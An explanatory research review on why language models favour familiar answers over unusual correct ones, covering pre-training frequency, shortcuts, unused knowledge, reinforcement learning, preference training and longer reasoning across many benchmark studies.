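Models have trouble learning about things that text rarely mentions. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued pre-training several models on documents containing updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned a fact was how often the fact's subject appeared in the pre-training text. A falling loss was a poor guide to whether the model had learned the facts. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went through the same documents 100 times, its loss fell and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

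Missing knowledge may explain some missed diagnoses, since training on published cases helped most with the rarest diseases. It is a poor explanation for the car wash mistake, because strong models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers tested, and most of those are far more obscure than the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

People may also leave a fact unsaid because it is obvious. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. Few people have a reason to describe a keyboard key by key, because anyone can look at one. GPT-4 had learned part of the layout from text, but not enough to do the task well. It improved when the prompt listed the letter pairs but still made many mistakes, so missing information was only part of the problem.

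A narrower version of this explanation fits the car wash better. Models may know that the car has to be there but have read hardly any passages in which someone drives a very short distance for that reason. If so, more explicit reasoning in the training text might help. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that average scores were 9 percentage points higher after pre-training on a larger, more diverse collection of reasoning examples than on a smaller, less diverse one. The gains were largest in maths, science and code, while scores on commonsense and general knowledge changed little. This is mild evidence against the explanation, but text that helps with maths and code may not spell out many everyday constraints.

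### Shortcuts that usually work

"Walk if it's close" is nearly always good advice, so a model can lower its loss by learning this rule without the exceptions. It then gives too much weight to distance, even if it knows every relevant fact.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) traces how models pick up and drop such rules during training. The task is to compare two things by some quantity, such as the lengths of two rivers (an invented example). Early in training, the models' answers depended on how common the two names were in text. Later, they depended on the order in which the question mentioned the names. OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept relying on order. The 13-billion-parameter version began to compare the quantities after about a trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion version did so earlier. Smaller models trained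 for the study did not learn to compare quantities when the training text contained too few examples of the task.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models of different designs and sizes go through similar phases. Early reliance on simple patterns may therefore be common, though it needn't last.

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) tested how people and GPT-3 respond when they can't give the usual answer. They asked both for plans to reach 28 goals, from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof, and for explanations of 28 unexpected outcomes. They then banned the noun that people had used most often in answering each question, and finally all the concrete nouns that people had used. For example, a plan for washing the dishes might have to avoid mentioning a sponge.

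Raters who didn't know the source of each answer preferred people's answers in every condition. The bans lowered the ratings of GPT-3's answers more than people's. Unusual goals also lowered the ratings of GPT-3's plans more, but explanations showed no such pattern. This fits a model that relies on familiar answers, but GPT-3 may also have been bad at obeying a list of banned words. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it is a historical baseline and not a guide to current models.

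Collins and colleagues also tried separating language from planning. On simpler problems about stacking objects, the language model Codex translated each goal into a formal language, and a search program found the plan. This worked much better than having GPT-Neo write the plan directly; GPT-Neo solved none of the most constrained problems. The search program probably accounts for much of the difference, but the two methods also used different language models.

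Frequency in the training text doesn't fully determine which cases a model gets wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicted which combinations of familiar concepts a model would fail on. In 11 of 13 settings, a measure based on how the model represents the concepts internally correlated more strongly with failure than the concepts' frequency or co-occurrence did. The paper also trained small models on identical data with different random starting values. Each model's own measure predicted its failures better than the other models' measures did, so chance differences in training affect which cases fail.

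### Knowledge that stays unused

A model may have a fact and the ability to reason with it, but not use them on a particular question. For example, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, with the letters shifted along the alphabet by 1 to 25 places. Its accuracy averaged 32% across the shifts. It was nearly perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. However, the number version didn't test whether it knew each letter's place in the alphabet, which it needed to decode the words.

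The design also separated the effects of answer probability, memorisation and errors in individual steps on accuracy. GPT-4 scored 70% when the answers were common words such as "mariner" and 26% when they were improbable strings such as "xcbrouw". Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which suggests memorisation, because that shift takes the most steps but is the most common in text. Otherwise, accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, as expected if each step carried some risk of error. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

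Wording can also affect whether a model uses an ability. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. GPT-4 did better when told that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They used unusual temperatures above 500 degrees to make memorised answers less likely. But an uninformative opening sentence also helped, so not all of the gain came from reminding the model of something it knew.

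In another example, a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. When prompted to answer before explaining, GPT-4 gave the pen's price as $1.25. It then correctly worked out that the pencil costs $2.25, which leaves $0.25 for the pen, but still repeated its answer of $1.25.

### What does scale change?

Larger models can learn rarer things. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added examples of two artificial tasks to the pre-training text of OLMo models at controlled frequencies. Models represented the tasks better internally when they were larger or had seen more examples. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that the probabilities larger models give to words depend less on how common those words are overall. This dependence also peaked early in training and then weakened.

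This should reduce errors due to missing knowledge and crude shortcuts. It doesn't guarantee that a constraint will outweigh a cue, because a larger model may also learn the cue better. If both terms in the earlier example doubled, the total would be +12 − 8 = +4, and the probability of the wrong option would rise from 88% to 98%.

The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on most of the 2023 tasks but was still sensitive to probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, did better on the car-wash question than many larger ones. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that, across 19 open models, the type of training predicted performance better than size did. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from later training.

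### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what would help a model that has got a question wrong:

| Explanation | If asked about the fact separately | If the question states the fact | Text that should help in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Wrong | Right | Passages that contain the fact |
| The obvious goes unsaid (narrower form) | Right | Right if the question also says why the fact matters | Passages in which the fact decides a choice |
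| Learned shortcut | Right | Often still wrong | Passages in which the cue misleads |
| Unused knowledge | Right | Right | Possibly none |

Some of these results already exist. Stating the constraint helped two of the weaker models on CORE-100. They probably knew the facts already, which suggests that they had failed to use them. This doesn't rule out the narrower idea about unsaid facts, because a clause such as "the couch is too heavy to carry" also shows why the fact matters.

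The cause may also differ between models, since copying internal activity from a version of the question that stated the constraint helped Qwen3-14B but not GPT-OSS-20B.

A stronger test would control the pre-training text. Researchers could invent a kind of shop and a rule about what its customers must bring, then add passages about the shop to the text. They would separately vary how often the text states the rule, how often the rule determines what someone does, and how often a short distance is a good reason to walk. They would also need to train several copies of the model from different random starting values, since models trained on identical data can fail in different ways.

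If the models could state the rule after reading a few passages but followed it only after reading many examples of people acting on it, the weakness would come from text that leaves the connection between fact and choice unstated. If they stopped following the rule only when short distances became a very reliable reason to walk, the weakness would come from using distance as a shortcut.

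## Does post-training close the gap?

Xiong and colleagues used Com² to test post-training and reported that it eases the weakness. They generated new questions by the same process as the benchmark's main set, then fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, to imitate worked answers to them. Both models improved a lot on the main set, including the Intervention questions, and much less on the detective stories. The paper shows these results in a chart without printing the scores, so it's hard to say how much of the gap the training closed.

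The paper reports 8,386 training questions, but its counts for the five tasks add up to 8,368. Half are Direct questions (4,184) and a third are Intervention questions (2,757). There are about 475 questions each for Decision, Transition and Counterfactual.

### Learning to reason or learning the test

The Intervention questions are built so that the usual ending is always wrong. A model trained on 2,757 of them could learn to reject that ending without learning to check whether the added event prevents it. It would score well on Com² but give bad advice whenever an added event made no difference.

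One of the paper's examples suggests that the training taught at least some of the recipe. Someone watches a meteor shower and decides to organise a gathering for the next one, but then develops a sudden interest in astronomy instead, and the model must choose the likely outcome. Before training, LLaMA chose deeper friendships through shared experiences, because it treated the interest as casual. After training, it chose the benchmark's answer, enrolling in an advanced astrophysics course, and rejected the friendships because they were "related to the first causal chain".

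The question doesn't mention any causal chains. GPT-4o-mini was given two of them when it wrote the training examples, and LLaMA seems to have learned from those examples to refer to them. The benchmark's answer is also doubtful, since few people who take a sudden interest in astronomy enrol in an advanced course.

One example can't show how much of the improvement came from such habits. The scores may also have risen because the models learned to pay more attention to added events. Testing the models with harmless added events would help to separate the two explanations. In the earlier example about the employee under pressure, the company might cancel the office party but not the training. A model that had learned to weigh the event would go back to "success", while one that had learned the recipe would still choose "breakdown".

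The detective stories are a better test of transfer because they differ more from the training questions. But much of the improvement on them was on Decision, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models simply couldn't handle questions with several right answers before training. The trained models also did worse on the detective stories than Open-O1 and Marco-o1, two reasoning models that other developers had built from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B.

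On the main Intervention questions, though, those reasoning models scored 30.4% and 31.8%, no better than the 30.4% and 34.0% of the models they came from. General training in reasoning didn't raise scores on these questions, while training on questions from the same generator raised them a lot. This could be because the answers follow conventions that a model can learn only from examples, or because handling sudden events is a skill that needs its own practice.

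Transition improved much less than the other tasks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Decision and Counterfactual had just as few.

### Training on other causal problems

Training on problems from a different source avoids the worry about shared conventions. In 2026, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on UniCo, their set of 66,603 computer-generated causal problems. Each problem has three to ten variables and an answer that software calculates exactly. The problems cover 18 types of question and appear as symbols, Python code or stories. Larger open models supplied the worked answers.

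| Model | UniCo's own test, before | After | Com², before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 | 51.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 53.0 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.4 | 38.2 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

The models gained an average of 22.9 points on UniCo's own test and 1.2 on Com². With 991 Com² questions, a score near 75 has a margin of error of roughly 2.7 points, so the Com² changes could easily be due to chance.

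These Com² scores also aren't direct evidence about the original finding, because they cover only the Counterfactual and Decision questions. A model could become better at noticing a blocking event without improving on these two tasks, or the reverse.

Results were better on 200 other everyday questions, which test causal understanding and come from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The three models gained 9.2, 7.5 and 2.2 points. But the choice of training problems matters. When Dai and colleagues trained the same models on CDCR, a narrower set adapted from an existing benchmark, all three got worse on Com², by 1.9 to 5.3 points.

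UniCo also made the models' reasoning more consistent. In one test, the experimenters plant a line of reasoning and check whether the model's later steps and final answer agree with it. Qwen3-4B's score on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 94.6%. This consistency is closer to depth than to breadth, and it could even hinder breadth. In the lamp question, a model that has begun to explain how to change a bulb needs to drop that line of reasoning when it reaches the detail about the dark street.

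### One try or a thousand

In these experiments, the models imitated answers that other models had written. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, explains that in reinforcement learning the model instead makes several attempts at a problem, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model can find by chance an approach that no worked example contains. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and about whether reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already find.

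They usually measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability *p*, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose a model suggests a power cut in one answer out of 200, so *p* is 0.005. Someone who asks once will almost certainly hear about the bulb. In 1,024 tries, though, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.995<sup>1024</sup>, or 99.4%. If reinforcement learning raised *p* to 0.5, a single answer would be right 100 times as often, but pass@1,024 would hardly change because it was already close to 100%.

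Training can also raise a model's success rate on a single try while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. In a made-up example, a test has nine ordinary problems and one that needs an unusual approach. Before training, a model solves each ordinary problem 50% of the time and the unusual one 0.5% of the time. After training, the rates are 80% and 0.01%. Its average on a single try has risen from 45% to 72%, but its average pass@1,024 has fallen from 99.9% to 91%, because 1,024 tries now turn up the unusual solution only about 10% of the time. A developer who measured only single tries would miss this decline.

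Reinforcement learning puts unusual solutions at a particular disadvantage because it can reward only what the model produces. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, there is about an 8% chance that at least one succeeds. Otherwise, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that, under standard methods, the problems that most require new patterns of reasoning provide no signal, and argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this.

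### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

The dispute took shape with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which reported that reinforcement learning often made models more accurate on the first try, but that the same models without this training did as well or better when given many tries. On this account, the training shifts probability among solutions the model could already reach, and the model stops finding some rare ones.

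Several results from late 2026 fit this account. *What Broke & Why* reports that during its own training, first-try accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 tries fell by about three.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries and was right 23.5% of the time on average, so the problems were already within its ability. Much of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format. But over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run improved the reasoning itself.

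*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on physics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The untrained models solved 85% of the problems that the trained ones solved, and the trained ones solved 83% of those that the untrained ones solved. So the trained models failed about as many problems that only the untrained ones had solved as they newly solved themselves. Some of these differences were luck, since a model that solves a problem only occasionally can easily fail all eight attempts.

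The same study checked whether the trained model's solutions contained new ideas. It took problems that the trained model had solved and the untrained model had failed, and listed the steps that appeared only in the trained model's solution. Of 60 such steps, 49 appeared in other attempts by the untrained model, so it could already produce most of them some of the time.

#### Problems that a thousand tries didn't solve

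If a model can already solve nearly every problem on a test within 1,024 tries, the test can't show whether training has enabled it to solve new ones. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore collected problems that models had failed. They started with 53,682 maths problems and discarded those with ambiguous answers and those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve within 16 tries. To guard against wrong answer keys, they kept a problem only if GPT-5-Mini or o4-mini also arrived at the listed answer. They gave 21 open models 1,024 tries at each remaining problem. The final set has 181 problems, each of which at least one model never solved.

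The problems are on ordinary high-school topics, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10 as rated by GPT-5. For each trained model, the relevant problems are those that its starting model had failed 1,024 times:

| Trained model | Training | Failed by the starting model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron, 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
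| Nemotron, 1.5B, version 2 | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Even the small gains may be partly luck. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. So the starting model might have solved some of these problems on a second run without any training. Because the answers are whole numbers, a model can also reach the right one through faulty reasoning when it has so many tries.

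Skywork-OR1's 21% is harder to dismiss. Its developers used a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's attempts more varied, and a method for keeping them varied during training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration helped. This is plausible, but Skywork-OR1 is also larger and had a different starting point.

The much larger gains in the last two rows came from distillation, in which a model learns to imitate long worked solutions by a stronger one. The models and training data differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that small models can learn solutions far outside their usual range when shown them, and that the hard part is finding those solutions unaided. The same may be true of unusual branches in everyday questions, although a model can see that a maths problem needs a solution, whereas nothing in the lamp question indicates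 that the obvious answer is wrong.

#### When the familiar method stops working

In *OMEGA*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Sun, Hu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a trained model can give up its usual approach. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by reinforcement learning, on 1,000 problems at a time, and then tested them on three kinds of new problem. Some were harder versions of the training problems, some combined two skills the model had practised separately, and some looked familiar but needed a different strategy.

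In one example of the last kind, the training problems ask how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The practised method is to count case by case, according to the number of c's. The test problem asks how many words of length *n* one can make from three letters, with *n* − 1 copies of each. Counting by cases soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. It is easier to start with the 3<sup>*n*</sup> words possible with unlimited copies and subtract the three that repeat a single letter *n* times, which are the only ones the limit rules out. This gives 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 3, or 240 for five-letter words.

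Reinforcement learning helped a great deal with familiar problems but less with problems that combined skills. *OMEGA*, a summary by Dziri (2025) for the Allen Institute for AI, reports average gains of 38 percentage points on the kinds of problem used in training and 19 on moderately harder versions. Accuracy on one type of geometry problem rose from 13% to 69%, but gains on problems that combined two practised skills were typically below 6 points.

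On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy often stayed at 0% after training. One of the seven groups improved by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of its easier problems. In the group on matrix rank, the model started at 70% on the problems that needed a new strategy. Training lowered that accuracy by 30 points, while raising accuracy on the familiar problems by 56.

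That drop is the most worrying result for breadth, since practice with the usual method seems to have displaced an approach the model was already using successfully. However, it comes from a single group of problems, and the training rewarded the usual method every time, so the model gained nothing by checking for exceptions. Mixing in problems on which the usual method fails might have prevented the drop, but the experiment didn't test this.

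#### The case for new strategies

The strongest reply comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Nobody can be sure that an ordinary language model's solution is new, because it might have been in the pre-training text. To avoid this problem, they trained a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The goal is to reduce a long string of letters to one target letter, using rules that replace certain shorter strings with a single letter, such as "dff" with "b". The model saw only single replacements during pre-training.

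The model then had to solve puzzles within 256 tokens. On the harder puzzles, writing out every replacement took more than that, so the model had to combine several replacements into one. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest test puzzles in 1,024 tries. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 tries.

The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they could see what had changed. The model first became better at single replacements. Much later, it began to merge them into one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" directly. The model discovered many such shortcuts and reused them on new puzzles. Researchers who stopped training early would have seen only the first improvement and might have concluded that reinforcement learning adds nothing else.

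Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. Performance improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step too. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

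A similar effect appeared in an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. After training, the model solved problems within 16 tries that it had rarely solved within 1,024 tries before.

These findings are compatible with *OMEGA*'s because the two studies rewarded different things. Sun and colleagues rewarded two skills separately and hoped the model would combine them. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the model on puzzles it could solve only by combining steps, along with easier ones it could already sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning seems able to build new strategies from familiar parts if the reward depends on those strategies and the model occasionally succeeds.

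Longer training may also help, but the evidence is weaker outside artificial tasks. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 paper arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can let models solve previously inaccessible problems. The Nemotron models in the table above come from that project, and version 2's longer training made two more of the 115 problems solvable.

All of this concerns puzzles, maths and physics, where a program can usually check the answer. Merging two replacements into one is also quite different from noticing that a dark street means a power cut. For everyday questions, minimal pairs such as those in CORE-100 could provide a suitable reward, because a model that follows a fixed habit gets at most half of them right. The stronger models already answer many of these questions correctly, so training would have some correct answers to reinforce.

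### Why training closes off branches

The way developers write training examples may explain some of the lost variety. *Reasoning modes*, a 2026 research post, uses a small arithmetic puzzle to show how. A list of definitions starts from *n* = 10, and two other letters depend on *n*. Only one of them leads to *x*, the value the model has to find. Someone writing a worked solution that starts from *n* picks the right letter at once without saying why, because they already know where each path leads. Working backwards from *x* avoids this choice.

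Models that learned from the forward solutions became more and more confident at the fork, even when they took the wrong path, so they solved fewer problems when given many tries. The same thing happened with reinforcement learning. Models that learned from backward solutions to the same problems showed no such loss.

Many worked answers to everyday questions probably have the same flaw. Suppose a light goes out and the street is dark too. An answer that immediately blames a power cut gives a model the conclusion, but doesn't show how the dark street ruled out a blown bulb. An answer that weighed both causes would show how to choose between them.

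The post also tested two ways of mixing equal numbers of solutions in words and solutions in code. When each problem came with only one kind, the model became confident about which to use for a given problem and lost variety, but it could still use either kind when trained on both for each problem. Showing several approaches to the same case may therefore do more for breadth than adding unusual cases to the training data.

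Some of the lost variety could be recovered without more training. Forcing the model to start its answer with different words, chosen from its eight most likely first tokens, restored much of its success over many tries. The model could still follow other lines of reasoning, but it rarely did so on its own.

### What people reward

For questions whose answers a program can't check, developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. This could favour common answers if people prefer what sounds familiar.

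A short calculation shows how. A common form of this training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible balance, the log-odds of the usual answer against an unusual one are:

*s*<sub>after</sub> = *s*<sub>before</sub> + (*r*<sub>usual</sub> − *r*<sub>unusual</sub>) / *β*

Here *r* is the reward for each answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, but people give a small bonus for familiarity. If the bonus is *α* times the natural logarithm of the answer's original probability, the formula becomes:

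*s*<sub>after</sub> = (1 + *α*/*β*) × *s*<sub>before</sub>

If the model originally gave the usual answer 80% of the time, the odds were 4 to 1. When *α* equals *β*, the log-odds double, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the unusual answer's share falls from 20% to 6%, even though nobody judged it to be worse. The size of this effect in practice depends on how strongly real raters favour familiar answers, which the calculation does not measure.

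Preference training can also shift a model towards the right answer when people notice the decisive fact. In the poll about the car wash, 71.5% chose "drive". If people comparing two answers split the same way, a standard method of turning choices into rewards would give "drive" a reward ln(0.715/0.285), or 0.92, higher than the alternative. With *β* at 0.1 (chosen for illustration), this would shift the log-odds by 9.2 towards driving. Qwen3-32B's log-odds favoured walking by 4.9 when the car wash was 10 metres away, so the shift would reverse its answer.

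That assumes the training data includes questions of this kind and that most raters get them right. Where most raters make the same mistake as the model, preference training will reinforce it.

### An answer that brute force would probably have missed

Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, and at least one of their answers looks nothing like a routine choice among familiar possibilities.

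The Jacobian conjecture states that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this long-standing conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

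This is good evidence that a current model can help to reach a very unusual answer. It doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the ability could have come from pre-training, post-training or the way people used the model. When candidates are easy to check, a mathematician can discard a thousand failures and keep the one that works, so even a tiny *p* may be enough. Someone standing in a dark hall will probably ask only once before going to look for a bulb, so a tiny *p* is unlikely to help them.

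## Does longer reasoning close the gap?

Someone standing in a dark hall may ask only once, but a model could spend longer on that one question, or software could run the question many times before showing an answer. Xiong and colleagues name slow thinking, along with post-training, as a way to ease limited breadth. The term covers several things in their paper:

- A developer can train a model to write long reasoning by default.
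- A model can do more computation on a particular question, by writing at greater length or by making several attempts.
- Someone else can write an analysis of the question and put it in the prompt.

Their evidence that slow thinking helps on Com² comes mostly from supplied analyses, which say little about what a model can do alone.

### Reasoning models and their relatives

Four of the reasoning models that took Com² have a close relative among the ordinary models. Developers built Open-O1 and R1-distilled from versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Marco-o1 from Qwen2-7B, and QwQ-32B from Qwen2.5-32B. Every model had to write an analysis before answering, so the comparison is between longer and shorter reasoning, not between some and none. The scores are percentages:

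| | Main set: Intervention | Main set: Decision | Detective: Decision | Detective: Intervention | Detective: Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 58.0 | 37.6 | 48.9 | 74.2 |
| Open-O1 | 30.4 | 41.7 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| R1-distilled | 30.0 | 56.5 | 60.2 | 54.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 34.0 | 59.3 | 28.1 | 57.8 | 78.2 |
| Marco-o1 | 31.8 | 41.8 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.8 | 65.2 | 30.2 | 54.9 | 79.2 |
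| QwQ-32B | 32.0 | 59.8 | 41.8 | 44.4 | 69.9 |

None of the four reasoning models beat its relative on the main Intervention questions. The differences are at most 2.2 points, well within sampling error, so longer reasoning might still help or hurt a little, but it clearly didn't remove the gap between Direct and Intervention.

On the detective stories, three of the four models averaged 8 or 9 points higher than their relatives. Most or all of that difference came from Decision questions. Marco-o1 gained 34.5 points on Decision but lost 3.8 on Intervention and 6.5 on Counterfactual.

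Xiong and colleagues infer that reasoning models have a greater advantage on harder tasks, and attribute their lower scores on the main set to overthinking. The scoring rule may also contribute, because all four reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on the main set's Decision questions. One wrong selection forfeits the whole score, so a model that selects only its most confident options will gain on questions where it used to include a wrong one, and lose on questions where it used to find the full set. If reasoning models select options this way, their scores could rise on one set and fall on the other without any change in how well they reason. Counting how many options each model selected would test this.

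### An analysis that already contains the answer

Every Com² question comes with a written analysis. When Xiong and colleagues added these analyses to the prompts for Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, both models improved substantially on both sets, though less on Decision. The paper shows the gains only in a chart.

GPT-4o-mini was given the causal chains and wrote each analysis in the main set together with the question, options and answer. For Intervention questions, its instructions specified that the answer should be the end of the second chain. They also suggested reflecting in the analysis on where the added event cuts the first chain, then continuing along the second. For the detective version, the prompt told the model to accuse an innocent person first, then notice the essential clue and correct itself. The prompt also gave the criminal's name after the words "The answer MUST be".

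The printed examples show how much of the answer the analyses give away. In one Intervention question, a child snaps a twig and a nearby animal senses danger. The analysis dismisses two options as irrelevant and concludes that the animal would probably hide in a burrow, "as indicated in Option B". In a question about the stolen coronet in another Sherlock Holmes story, the analysis ends by naming the thief.

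A model can score well on such questions by copying the conclusion, even if it is wrong. The analysis of "Silver Blaze" favours Fitzroy Simpson as the culprit because he had bet heavily against the horse. In Conan Doyle's story, Simpson did not kill the trainer, but the benchmark counts "Fitzroy Simpson" as the right answer.

The experiment shows that models can use a good analysis when they are given one, but it doesn't show that they can produce one. Similarly, a person in a dark house who finds a note reading "The whole street is out, so it's a power cut" can give the right explanation, even if they would never have looked out of the window.

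The result still shows that these models didn't stick to the usual ending when the prompt contained reasons against it, much as the weaker models on CORE-100 did better when the question stated the constraint. A more informative experiment would supply an analysis from a model that had seen only the question. Researchers could also supply equally fluent analyses that argue for the usual ending. If these analyses lowered scores as much as the original ones raised them, the models were probably following whichever analysis they were given.

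### When a model writes more

Switching extended reasoning on and off in the same model is a more direct test. Extended reasoning can help a lot, as it did with recalling stored facts and MPAR-Bench's English items.

*BrainBench* reports smaller gains on everyday trap questions, 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models did much better on questions about social intent, but GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on naive physics errors and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on tricks about the scope of a phrase. Each category had about 15 answers, so these drops amount to only four and three answers, respectively.

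Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which this happens. In the simplest, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always two, but the prompt includes up to five distractors between the objects and the question, such as irrelevant statements about probability.

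The models were nearly always right with little or no extended reasoning. As the researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%. It often reached the simple answer in its written reasoning, then returned to the distractors. The models seemed to try to use every detail in the prompt, which helps when an odd detail matters but otherwise leads to mistakes. Considering more possibilities therefore improves breadth only if the model can also discard the irrelevant ones.

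Another version disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, a room of people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often began solving the birthday paradox instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, possibly because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. As in the car-wash mistake, a familiar feature of the question triggers a familiar response.

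In a third task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours spent studying was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were worse predictors. Showing it examples of students with their grades largely fixed this.

#### Does length cause the errors?

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In one setup, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they had each model answer each question five times, ranked the answers from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

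Ranking answers by length can't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. In the most dramatic result, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on counting questions with five distractors fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but the researchers saw no such pattern when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. On logic puzzles, nearly every model's longer answers were less accurate, yet Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did better overall when asked to reason for longer. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting task is stronger evidence of harm because it appeared both when the model chose how long to reason and when the researchers did.

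These tasks also don't show how common the harm is. Longer reasoning caused no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers wrote new ones.

Later studies use other tasks and reach mixed conclusions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports limited evidence that overthinking significantly harms Qwen3 models on its questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the effect of longer reasoning depends on post-training, because only some training methods produce models that can keep a long line of reasoning coherent. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found that stopping at a moderate length saved a lot of computation and kept accuracy comparable.

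*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives a larger estimate of the harm. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, accuracy at the end of reasoning was 9.03 points below the highest level measured during it. But choosing the highest point in hindsight exaggerates the loss. Suppose true accuracy is 70% throughout, and researchers measure it at ten points with 100 answers each. Chance alone would put the best measurement about 7 points above the last one, on average. The study also reports that most later steps left accuracy unchanged, so they were more often unnecessary than harmful.

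### How first answers survive

Longer reasoning would help with breadth if models used it to reconsider a wrong first answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured how often that happens. Across eight models, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

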